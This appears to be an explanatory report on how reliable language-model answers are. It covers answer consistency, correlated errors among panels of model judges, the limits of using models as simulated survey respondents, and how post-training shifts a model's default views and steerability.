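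Multiple-choice questions need their options shuffled too. Ding ran 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of the questions. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figure was 35%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Some of the agreement among repeated answers within a single order therefore came from the options' positions.

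Rewording a question can expose an unstable answer, but a misconception that the model has learned well may appear under every wording. On 28% of the questions that Ding's participants gave to GPT-4.1, every participant who asked the question got a consistent wrong answer, even though they had written their own prompts. Usually only two or three people had asked each question, and a few of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

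Token probabilities can show uncertainty that the answers don't, if the provider makes them available. The probabilities are most useful at the token where the answer could have differed, such as the name of the supplier. Averages over a whole reply mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about wording. Liu's results suggest that these averages help only a little on factual questions. Token entropy detected errors better on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.724, but reply length alone scored 0.849.

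A high probability can also mean different things under different settings. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals, including the probability of the answer. For the smaller Qwen3, a high probability raised the predicted chance of correctness with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. The reversal might not appear if the probability were used alone, since the other five signals affect its weight. It may occur because the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so the probability reflects how firmly the reasoning points to that answer more than how strong the evidence is.

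Repeated sampling sometimes reveals uncertainty that token probabilities don't show. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that a model with half a billion parameters answered "D" with a token entropy of 0.000, but gave D, A, B, D and C when sampled five times. With entropy that low, all five answers should have been the same, so the two measurements probably used different prompts or settings. The example is a reason to measure both under the same conditions before comparing them.

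Asking the model whether its answer is true is a poor substitute for checking. In Liu's test on TruthfulQA, the model labeled 89.7% of its answers "True", of which 41.9% were correct, and its stated confidence was slightly worse than chance at detecting errors. Checking requires information from outside the model, which a user can get by running the code, redoing the calculation, finding the original source or looking up supplier A's actual delivery times. Asking a different model may also help, but models can share errors.

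Someone with many questions can estimate how often unanimous answers are wrong by checking a random sample of them. This gives an error rate for their own model and type of question, which a published AUROC can't provide. If all the answers in a sample of 60 are right, the error rate for similar answers could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence.

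## Drawing conclusions from agreement between models

If nine models from seven companies all recommend supplier A, their agreement is stronger evidence for A than one model's recommendation only to the extent that the models tend to make different mistakes.

### The jury theorem

The case for counting votes goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. For an odd number of voters $n$, the probability that the majority is right is

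$$P_n = \sum_{m > n/2} \binom{n}{m} p^m (1-p)^{n-m}$$

If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as more voters are added. For example, if each of nine voters is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

Voters who never communicate can still make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence, concepts and methods influence many votes at once. Language models share much of their training text, and models on a panel usually get the same prompt.

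Differences in difficulty between questions are enough to correlate errors, and they limit a panel of models just as they limit a vote over one model's repeated answers. If each of nine voters is right 80% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is 70%. Even if the votes on any one question are independent, the majority is right about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% if each voter were right 70% of the time on every question.

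The theorem therefore requires errors that are independent given the question, and voters who are more likely to be right than wrong on that question. These requirements are hard to meet together. Holding more shared influences fixed makes independence more plausible, but it also makes it more likely that we are looking at a case that misleads most voters. Running models at temperature 0 comes close to fixing everything, because each model's answer to a given prompt hardly varies. The models' errors on that prompt have almost no randomness left to correlate, and the vote is right only if enough of the models are right.

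### Counting effective votes

To measure how far two models err together, score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then calculate the correlation $\phi$ between the two models' scores. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula for how often both are wrong, given their error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

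Two models that are each wrong on 32.5% of questions would both be wrong on 11% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.391 between their errors, they would both be wrong on 19%.

A formula from survey sampling, due to Leslie Kish, converts the average correlation into an *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. The average of $k$ independent scores with variance $\sigma^2$ has variance $\sigma^2/k$. If the scores have a mean correlation of $\bar\phi$, the variance is larger by a factor of $1+(k-1)\bar\phi$, so the effective number of votes is

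$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

For nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

The effective number doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right, because it uses only correlations between pairs of models. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and no two models' errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the majority is right 50% of the time. If each question has either exactly one model wrong or all three, and the four possible patterns are equally common, the majority is right 75% of the time. If each question has either no models wrong or exactly two, again with four equally common patterns, the majority is right only 25% of the time.

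Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations also underestimate how often all models fail together in real data. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that they would all fail only 2.3%. A vote can't select an answer that no model gave, so the share of questions that every model gets wrong limits the accuracy of any vote.

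### Nine judges, two effective votes

The figure of 2.18 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tests panels of model judges. The panel was GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all at temperature 0.

In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common human label counted as correct. Kohli sampled equally from pairs with low, medium and high human disagreement.

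The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. To estimate how accurate the panel would be if its judges made errors independently, Kohli measured how often each judge confused each label with the others at each of the three levels of disagreement, then simulated votes with those error rates. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than the real one.

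All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. The simulation predicted almost no errors in such cases. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the pairs on which its members disagreed.

Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets. SNLI has the same kind of sentence pairs, AlphaNLI involves choosing which of two explanations fits a story better, and RewardBench involves choosing the better of two chatbot replies.

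| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, out of nine | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent vote | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. The established Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone, lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. Its best result, on AlphaNLI, closed about 11% of the gap to independent voting. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy raised the MNLI figure only to 72.2%. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

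Changing the prompt or the temperature made little difference. When the judges reasoned step by step, the mean correlation between them rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. This resembles Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a single model's wrong answers more alike.

### How much the human labels matter

The MNLI result depends on treating the most common human label as correct even when people disagree. If 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, and all nine judges pick the second, that counts as nine shared errors. All nine judges missed the most common label on 51 pairs, and on 22 of those, fewer than half the annotators had chosen it.

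Kohli's comparison with people shows that ambiguous questions alone reduce the effective number of votes. Ten labels drawn at random from the human annotations for each question counted as only 5.8 effective votes. The draws for any given question are independent by construction, so the whole loss comes from differences between questions. By the same formula, nine human labels would equal about 5.5 effective votes. The human baseline for the models' 2.18 is therefore about 5.5 instead of 9.

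The simulated vote is also a demanding standard, because its judges err at random within each of three broad levels of difficulty. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI with three levels and 13.5% with ten, and a finer measure might explain more.

Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the low number of effective votes. The panel still had only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

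None of the nine judges is from 2026, and the two GPT models date from 2024. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but the models in Chen's panel, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, still failed together more often than the pairwise correlations predicted.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

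Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across different companies and architectures. The models in a more accurate panel may therefore make fewer mistakes but agree more often when they are wrong.

Random choice is a low baseline for how often two models give the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of errors, two models that err independently will choose the same option $0.7^2+0.2^2+0.1^2$, or 54%, of the time when both are wrong. An incorrect answer key can also make models appear to share errors, especially accurate models, which will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. But a tempting wrong option makes a majority vote less reliable even if the models have nothing else in common.

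In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting among fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The vote also included several weak models, the worst of which was right on only 57.7% of questions, so shared errors may not be the only reason the vote was less accurate than the best model.

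### When a panel helps

On Colombian law, the best model beat the panel's vote, but the vote beat eleven of the fifteen models. The average model answered 74.6% of the questions correctly, almost ten points less than the vote. On MNLI, Kohli's panel beat its average judge by about 4.5 points. A panel therefore helps a user who doesn't know which model to trust. Identifying the best model requires questions with known answers, and the best model for Colombian law may not be the best for choosing suppliers.

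Kohli uses this distinction to explain why Verga and colleagues (2024) found that panels of smaller models judged better than a single large model. On this reading, the panels beat an average judge but might not have beaten the best one available.

Voting can add very little when the judges are about equally good. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested small models that marked answers as correct or incorrect. The best judge was right in 89.55% of cases, and panels of three improved on this by only 0.06 points.

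A panel of models can do better if a program learns from labelled examples when to trust the models' agreement. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) reports that this made answers more reliable with only three small models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and a few thousand examples. For example, the program can learn that agreement is a good sign on questions of basic common sense, and that a minority answer deserves more weight on a specialised subject.

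### Choosing models with different errors

Picking models from different companies doesn't vary their errors very much. The three most correlated pairs on Kohli's panel were all between models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93.

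Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models by training simple classifiers to read, from each model's internal state, whether it treated a claim as true. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. According to the formula for joint errors, part of the overlap comes from the models' individual error rates, which a lower correlation doesn't change.

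Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success with a measure of how models compose their answers. They collected the replies of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them by file compression. Suppose one text compresses to $a$ bytes, the other to $b$ bytes, where $b$ is no larger than $a$, and the two joined together to $c$ bytes. The distance between them is then

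$$d = \frac{c-b}{a}$$

Texts that share phrases and structure compress well together, so the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that they could predict from byte-shuffled copies of the same texts. The remainder reflects how the models order their text, rather than its length or the characters it uses.

This measure modestly predicted which models would share wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Its average rank correlation with shared errors was −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and for differences in meaning. Tieman and Markou then scored every possible panel of five models and compared the 200 most varied with other panels of similar accuracy. In the varied panels, at least three models agreed on a wrong answer for 11.4 questions in 100, against 12.7 in the comparison panels, a reduction of about a tenth. The varied panels reached a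 correct majority on 72.4 questions in 100, against 71.6. Choosing a panel this way requires no questions with known answers.

### Shared style and shared errors

The same experiment tested whether models that write similar things also make similar mistakes. Tieman and Markou measured differences in meaning with embeddings, as Jiang and colleagues did for open-ended answers. After adjusting for accuracy, these differences had almost no correlation with shared errors (−0.02), although two stronger embedding models showed a slightly clearer link. Two models can therefore write similar things and still make different mistakes.

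All 38 models gave fairly similar answers to the open-ended prompts, so the study can't show whether a model with very different answers would also make different mistakes. Shared training data could still cause both the similar answers and the similar mistakes.

The jury theorem assumes that one answer is correct. Many open-ended questions have no single correct answer, so the idea of a shared error doesn't apply to them. If a hundred models are asked to name a tree and all say "oak", none of them is wrong, and we can't learn anything about trees from their agreement.

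Agreement between models can also reflect a shared interpretation of the task. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the labels that two human raters had settled on. The models may have made the same mistakes, or they may have shared an understanding of the categories that differed from the raters'. The categories were probably hard to apply, since kappa between the two raters was only about 0.59 before they resolved their disagreements. Reading the disputed excerpts would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

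Models can give different reasons for the same answer without having reached it independently. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of models agreed on 81% of their answers to clinical questions, but the medical concepts they cited overlapped by only 9%. The models may have reached the same answer through different reasoning, or they may have settled on it for the same underlying reason and then written different justifications.

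### Checking a panel's agreement

A user who has questions with known answers can calculate $\bar\phi$ for their own panel. Kohli's estimates became stable at about 200 to 300 questions. Checking how often unanimous answers are wrong is also useful, because this can't be determined from pairwise correlations.

A user who doesn't know the correct answers can still look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. With an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. It can't expose cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A user could apply the check to the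 suppliers by asking in separate conversations whether A delivers faster than B and whether B delivers faster than A.

Neither check can make up for bad evidence. If all nine models are given the same brochure overstating how fast supplier A delivers, they may all recommend A because of that error, however differently they were trained.

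## Using models in place of survey respondents

A survey measures how opinions vary across a population, so plausible answers can still mislead if they are too similar. This is different from a panel voting on a question of fact, which has one right answer and works best when every member gives it.

Some researchers and companies now survey language models instead of people. A *simulated respondent* is a model answering a survey or experiment in the role of a person with stated attributes. Researchers usually start from the records of real people, such as the respondents to an earlier survey, and turn each person's age, sex, education and other attributes into a short description called a persona. The model gets the persona, a question and the answer options, and returns one answer. Repeating this for every persona produces a table like real survey data. Researchers use the table to estimate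 averages, compare groups, look for correlations between opinions, or work out how many people a real study would need.

### First hopes and an early warning

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the method under the name *silicon sampling*. They used GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. Internet users don't represent a country's population, so a model trained on web text doesn't either. But suppose the model has learned how people of each background $B$ vote. Researchers can then take the right mix of backgrounds from a representative survey and calculate the share of each vote $V$:

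$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

The survey supplies the distribution of backgrounds, $P(B)$, and the model supplies the distribution of answers given a background, $P(V \mid B)$. The result is right only if, for each background, the model gives each answer as often as real people do.

Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 take the role of each respondent in a real survey and list four words to describe supporters of a US political party, as the respondent had done. Other people, asked to guess who wrote each list, attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to humans. The researchers also found similar links between attributes, attitudes and votes in the two samples. They concluded that, for US politics, researchers could try out hypotheses on simulated respondents before paying for real ones.

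In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer as 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), rating how warmly each person felt towards various groups. The averages looked reasonable, but the ratings varied too little. When the researchers used the ratings to estimate how respondents' attributes relate to their feelings, 48% of the estimates differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign.

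They also showed that planning a study from simulated data can lead a researcher to recruit too few people. In one example, the researcher wants to know whether Americans' preference for their own party over the other has grown since 2012. It grew by 7.8 points in the human data, with a standard deviation of 31.4, and by 12.5 points in the simulated data, with a standard deviation of 16.1. Based on the simulated data, the researcher would need 33 people for a 99% chance of detecting the change, compared with about 300 based on the human data.

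One study used GPT-3, a base model, and the other used ChatGPT, which had gone through post-training, a process that often narrows a model's answers. The questions and tests also differed, so we can't conclude from the comparison that post-training caused the loss of variety.

### A current model and the World Values Survey

The loss is still large in newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's answers to 27 questions about immigration and ethics with those of 2,012 people in Singapore who had taken the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The model answered 30 times for each real person, using personas with 14 attributes, which gave 60,360 simulated respondents. One version of the test presented the questions in small groups, each in a new conversation, and the other presented them all at once.

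The simulated averages were off by about 0.4 human standard deviations in both versions. The simulated standard deviations were much further off, averaging 24% of the human standard deviation with separate conversations and 23% with a single prompt. On eight questions, including those about theft, bribery and terrorism, the simulated respondents all gave the same answer. For example, when asked whether benefits fraud can be justified, they all chose 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, while the human average was 2.51. For answers about homosexuality, the standard deviation was about 70% of the human one, so the model can vary its answers on at least some topics.

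Some of this loss would occur with any method that gives each persona its most likely answer. Most people say that theft is never justifiable, and knowing their age or education hardly changes the best guess, so nearly everyone is assigned the same answer and the spread almost disappears. Ordinary statistical models have the same problem. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, used a standard regression to predict answers to a Taiwanese election survey from demographic attributes, and the predictions kept only 38% of the human standard deviation. To reproduce the spread, a model has to give different answers for people with the same persona, in the right proportions, which narrowing makes difficult.

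### What lost variance does to a conclusion

The 95% margin of error for an average is about $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the answers and $n$ is the number of respondents. If $s$ is too small, the margin is too small by the same factor, and a standardized effect (a difference divided by the standard deviation) is too large. The table shows both errors for a simulation that keeps 24% of the human standard deviation but gets the difference between two groups exactly right.

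| | Human answers | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.24 |
| 95% margin with 1,000 respondents | 0.062 | 0.015 |
| Standardized effect for a difference of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Respondents per group for an 80% chance of detecting it | about 390 | about 23 |

The standardized effect looks about four times too large. The planned study is about 17 times too small, because the required sample size grows with the square of the standard deviation.

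Adding simulated respondents shrinks the margin of error further but does not reduce any bias. With 60,360 of them, the formula gives a margin of 0.002. If the simulated average is off by 0.4 standard deviations, as was typical in Singapore, the true average lies far outside that margin. The average answer of four people chosen at random would typically be about as close to the true average.

The formula also assumes that respondents are independent, but many simulated respondents are near copies. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) built panels of 500 simulated respondents, each defined by four attributes. Many respondents shared all four, so each panel contained only 57 to 120 different personas. The models gave nearly the same answers each time they were given the same persona.

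Lost variance also makes group membership look more important than it is. Suppose political views explain 10% of the variance in an attitude, and the other 90% lies within political groups. If a simulation gets every group's average right but keeps only a quarter of the standard deviation within groups, the variance within groups falls to a sixteenth. Political views then appear to explain

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90/16} \approx 64\%$$

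of the variance. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found a distortion of this size in four models. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models. Losing three quarters of the standard deviation within groups would raise 1.5% only to about 20%. The models also exaggerated the differences between groups, by a factor of two to four.

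This can lead to a bad decision even if nobody calculates a margin of error. Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to pick the group that held an attitude most strongly, as a marketing team might. They picked the wrong group in about half of the US cases and most of the international ones.

### Why matching each question is not enough

A researcher who knows the real distribution of answers to each question could adjust the simulated answers to match it. This would restore the variance in answers to each question, but the combinations of answers could still be unrealistic. Suppose half of a population wants higher taxes and more public spending, and the other half wants neither. If we draw each simulated respondent's two answers independently, both questions split evenly, as in the real population. But half of the simulated respondents want one without the other, which nobody in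 that population does.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a measure that detects this. They treat a person's answers to 100 questions as one point and measure the distance from each human respondent to the nearest simulated one. The *respondent coverage gap* is

$$\mathrm{RCG} = \frac{d_{H \to G}}{d_{H \to H}}$$

where $d_{H \to G}$ is the 95th percentile of those distances, and $d_{H \to H}$ is the 95th percentile of the distances from each human respondent to the nearest other human. A value of 1 means that the simulated respondents cover the population as well as another human sample would. Higher values mean that some kinds of people have no close simulated counterpart.

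The researchers tested six models on US respondents to the World Values Survey and ANES, comparing 100 people at a time with 100 simulated respondents who shared certain attributes. They also built simulated respondents with three statistical methods. The simplest draws every answer independently from the human distribution for that question. A Gaussian copula also accounts for how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are related. A latent class model assumes two types of respondent, each with its own distribution of answers.

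| Source of respondents | RCG, World Values Survey | RCG, ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Six language models, adjusted to match each question | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, which ignore any connection between opinions. This comparison favours the statistical methods, because they need survey data and were fitted to the same people used to judge them. The adjusted models are a fairer comparison, since they also use the human distribution for each question. They did better than independent draws, which suggests that the models have learned something about which opinions go together, but worse than the other two statistical methods.

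The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B's simulated respondents stayed close to typical people and missed unusual ones. On ANES, GPT-5.4 nano's respondents often had combinations of answers unlike any real person's. Generating more respondents brought only slow improvement. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 people, independent draws reached 1.00 on the World Values Survey, but the three models tested at that size were still between 1.09 and 1.13.

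Most of the six models were small or inexpensive. Larger models and more reasoning brought some scores slightly below those of independent draws on ANES, but none did better than the copula.

### Where simulated answers help

Some simulated averages are accurate. For Singapore, the average answers on euthanasia and on whether immigration causes social conflict were within 0.1 standard deviations of the human averages. But it is hard to know which simulated averages to trust without surveying people.

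Models often match a group's answers more closely when they give a probability for each option than when they answer as one person at a time. Chen and colleagues gave models a persona and asked for either a single answer or these probabilities. They compared the overall distribution with the human one, using a measure that is 0 when the two are identical. On US questions, the measure was 0.056 to 0.090 for single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 for probabilities.

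Doudkin went further and left out the personas. On three surveys that let people tick several options, models estimated directly what share of the population would tick each one. Their estimates were off by 6.3 percentage points on average, compared with 12.4 for panels of simulated respondents. The panels missed some common answers altogether. In the panels from two of five models, no simulated American reported visiting an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents did. The models may have memorized some of the published results. For three groups whose results were unpublished, neither method was more accurate than using the national figures.

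More detailed information about each person also helps. When Chen and colleagues gave models only demographic attributes, none predicted individual answers better than a table listing the usual answer for people with those attributes. Ku and colleagues gave models each person's answers to 28 other questions. The best model predicted 52% of the new answers correctly, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common answer and 58% for a statistical model trained on about 960 respondents. The standard deviation of the language models' answers was 67% to 85% of the human figure, far more than in Singapore. But the prompts also included the population's distribution of answers to each question, which may account for part of the improvement.

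Ku and colleagues also mention a study that gave models a two-hour interview with each person. The models predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own earlier answers. This is a strong result, but collecting the interviews takes far more work than an ordinary survey.

Better personas can make simulated opinions less uniform. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found that standard personas follow their party too closely, with opinions on unrelated issues 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. Raising the temperature or adding a life story reduced these correlations mostly by making answers random, so the same persona gave different answers when asked again. The researchers instead gave each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some lasting disagreements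 with its party, then adjusted the answers to match human totals for each party. In one test, this reduced the error in the correlations to 1.68, compared with at least 2.24 for other personas that answered about as consistently. The difference between two human samples was 1.10.

Simulated answers can also help to test a questionnaire before real people see it. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes using them to find ambiguous wording and questions that everyone answers alike, then leaving the simulated answers out of the final data. The risk is low if a person reviews every change. But a question that gets uniform answers in a simulation may divide real people, as the one about benefits fraud did in Singapore. The paper also suggests using the simulation to plan the sample size, but Bisbee and colleagues found an error of about ninefold in that use.

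### Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* combines simulated answers with a smaller set of real ones. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, apply it to US surveys. It needs a survey of $n$ people with known attributes and real answers $Y$, and a much larger file of $N$ people with the same attributes but no answers, such as census records. The model simulates an answer $f$ for everyone in both. If a bar stands for an average, the corrected average is

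$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{f}_{\text{file}} + \left(\bar{Y}_{\text{survey}} - \bar{f}_{\text{survey}}\right)$$

The first term is the average simulated answer in the large file. The second is the average difference between real and simulated answers in the survey.

Suppose the simulated answers to a question about divorce average 6.2 in the large file. For the 500 people in the survey, the simulated answers average 6.3 and the real ones 4.2. The simulation is therefore 2.1 too high, and the corrected estimate is $6.2 - 2.1 = 4.1$. This is slightly lower than the survey average of 4.2 because the 500 people happened to have attributes that go with somewhat higher answers than those of the population as a whole.

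The variance of the corrected average is approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n}$$

When $N$ is very large, only the second term matters, so the method is more precise than the survey alone if $Y - f$ varies less than $Y$. If the simulated answers are on the right scale and explain a share $R^2$ of the variance in real answers, the effective sample size is about $n/(1-R^2)$. An $R^2$ of 0.10 then improves precision as much as surveying about 11% more respondents.

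Lost variance does much less harm here, because the real answers determine the margin of error. If every simulated respondent gives the same answer, that answer cancels out of the formula and leaves the ordinary survey average, so the simulation neither helps nor hurts. If the simulated standard deviation is a quarter of the human one, the method improves precision as long as the correlation between simulated and real answers is above 0.125.

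The correction depends on several conditions:

- The survey and the large file must represent the same population and record attributes in the same way.
- The survey must be sound. If certain kinds of people refuse to take part, the method doesn't correct for their absence.
- The simulation must not have learned from the same answers that are used to correct it.
- The survey must be large enough to estimate the average error, including within any subgroup of interest.

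Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions about opinions and health, with a census file of over three million people. Statistical models trained on survey answers improved estimates of averages as much as surveying 7% to 12% more people would have. The gain from the best language models was equivalent to surveying less than 3% more people. Language models may be more useful for new questions, which have no earlier answers to train on. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people.

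A simpler method treats the simulation as a fixed number of extra respondents. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, say that a model is worth $r$ respondents if its estimates are as accurate, on average over many questions, as a random sample of $r$ people. If $n$ people give an average of $\bar{x}$ and the model estimates $c$, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{n\bar{x} + rc}{n + r}$$

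and is worth $n + r$ respondents. On 961 older survey questions, sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each. Combining all sixteen raised this only to 25, because they shared most of their errors.

This method helps most with small samples. A model worth 23 respondents more than triples the effective sample size of a survey with ten interviews, but adds only 2.3% to one with a thousand. Unlike prediction-powered inference, the method leaves some of the model's bias in the result. With 100 interviews, the model's estimate gets 19% of the weight, so 19% of its error remains. The method still improves estimates on average, but a tenth of the questions caused half of the best model's squared error, and a user can't tell in advance which questions those are.

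Including real answers in the prompt also helps. The strongest model's estimates for groups such as young voters were as informative as answers from 27 members of the group. When the prompt included the real result for the whole population, the estimates were as informative as answers from 163 members. Most of the improvement came from cancelling errors that the model makes for both the group and the population.

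Bang and colleagues also compared ways to allocate 50 interviews per question. Asking 50 people every question and combining their answers with the model's estimates was as informative as surveying 81 people. Asking 100 people half of the questions and having the model estimate the rest was as informative as surveying 72. They still recommend full human samples for single high-stakes questions, populations with little presence online, and studies of how answers to different questions are related.

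## Inferring a model's own views and character

Researchers also give surveys and personality tests to models without assigning them a persona, to learn about the models themselves. Suppose a model says in all fifty runs that people should put their own goals before their family's. This establishes its *default*, the answer it gives when the prompt specifies no perspective. We still don't know its *steerability*, meaning whether it could argue for family duty if asked. We also don't know what it would advise someone deciding whether to move home and care for a parent.

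A model's default response can be strong and still change easily. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models play games in which one player decides how to divide money. *What Do LLMs Want?* reports that most models favoured equal shares, apparently more strongly than people usually do. When the researchers hid the social setting of the game, the models moved towards keeping more for themselves.

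### Training models towards one side

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training that changes a model's default also makes the model harder to steer. It used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers that express opposite values. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, such as individual versus group goals and deference to authority versus equal voice.

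For each of three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4), they trained one copy towards each side of each dimension, or twelve copies per model. They kept about half of the questions for testing, including all those about work and family, and measured three things:

- The default is the share of questions on which the copy picks the trained side when the prompt is neutral.
- Steerability is the share on which it follows an instruction to answer from one side and, in a separate prompt, an instruction to answer from the other.
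- Recognition is the share on which it correctly picks the answer that matches a description of each side.

These are the averages for the Llama copies, which Dierking and colleagues first trained with SFT and later trained on recognition questions alone:

| | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
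| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default moved almost entirely to the trained side early in the first pass through the data. Steerability had fallen to 27% after 48 of roughly 1,400 training steps and kept falling. Both effects carried over to the questions about work and family.

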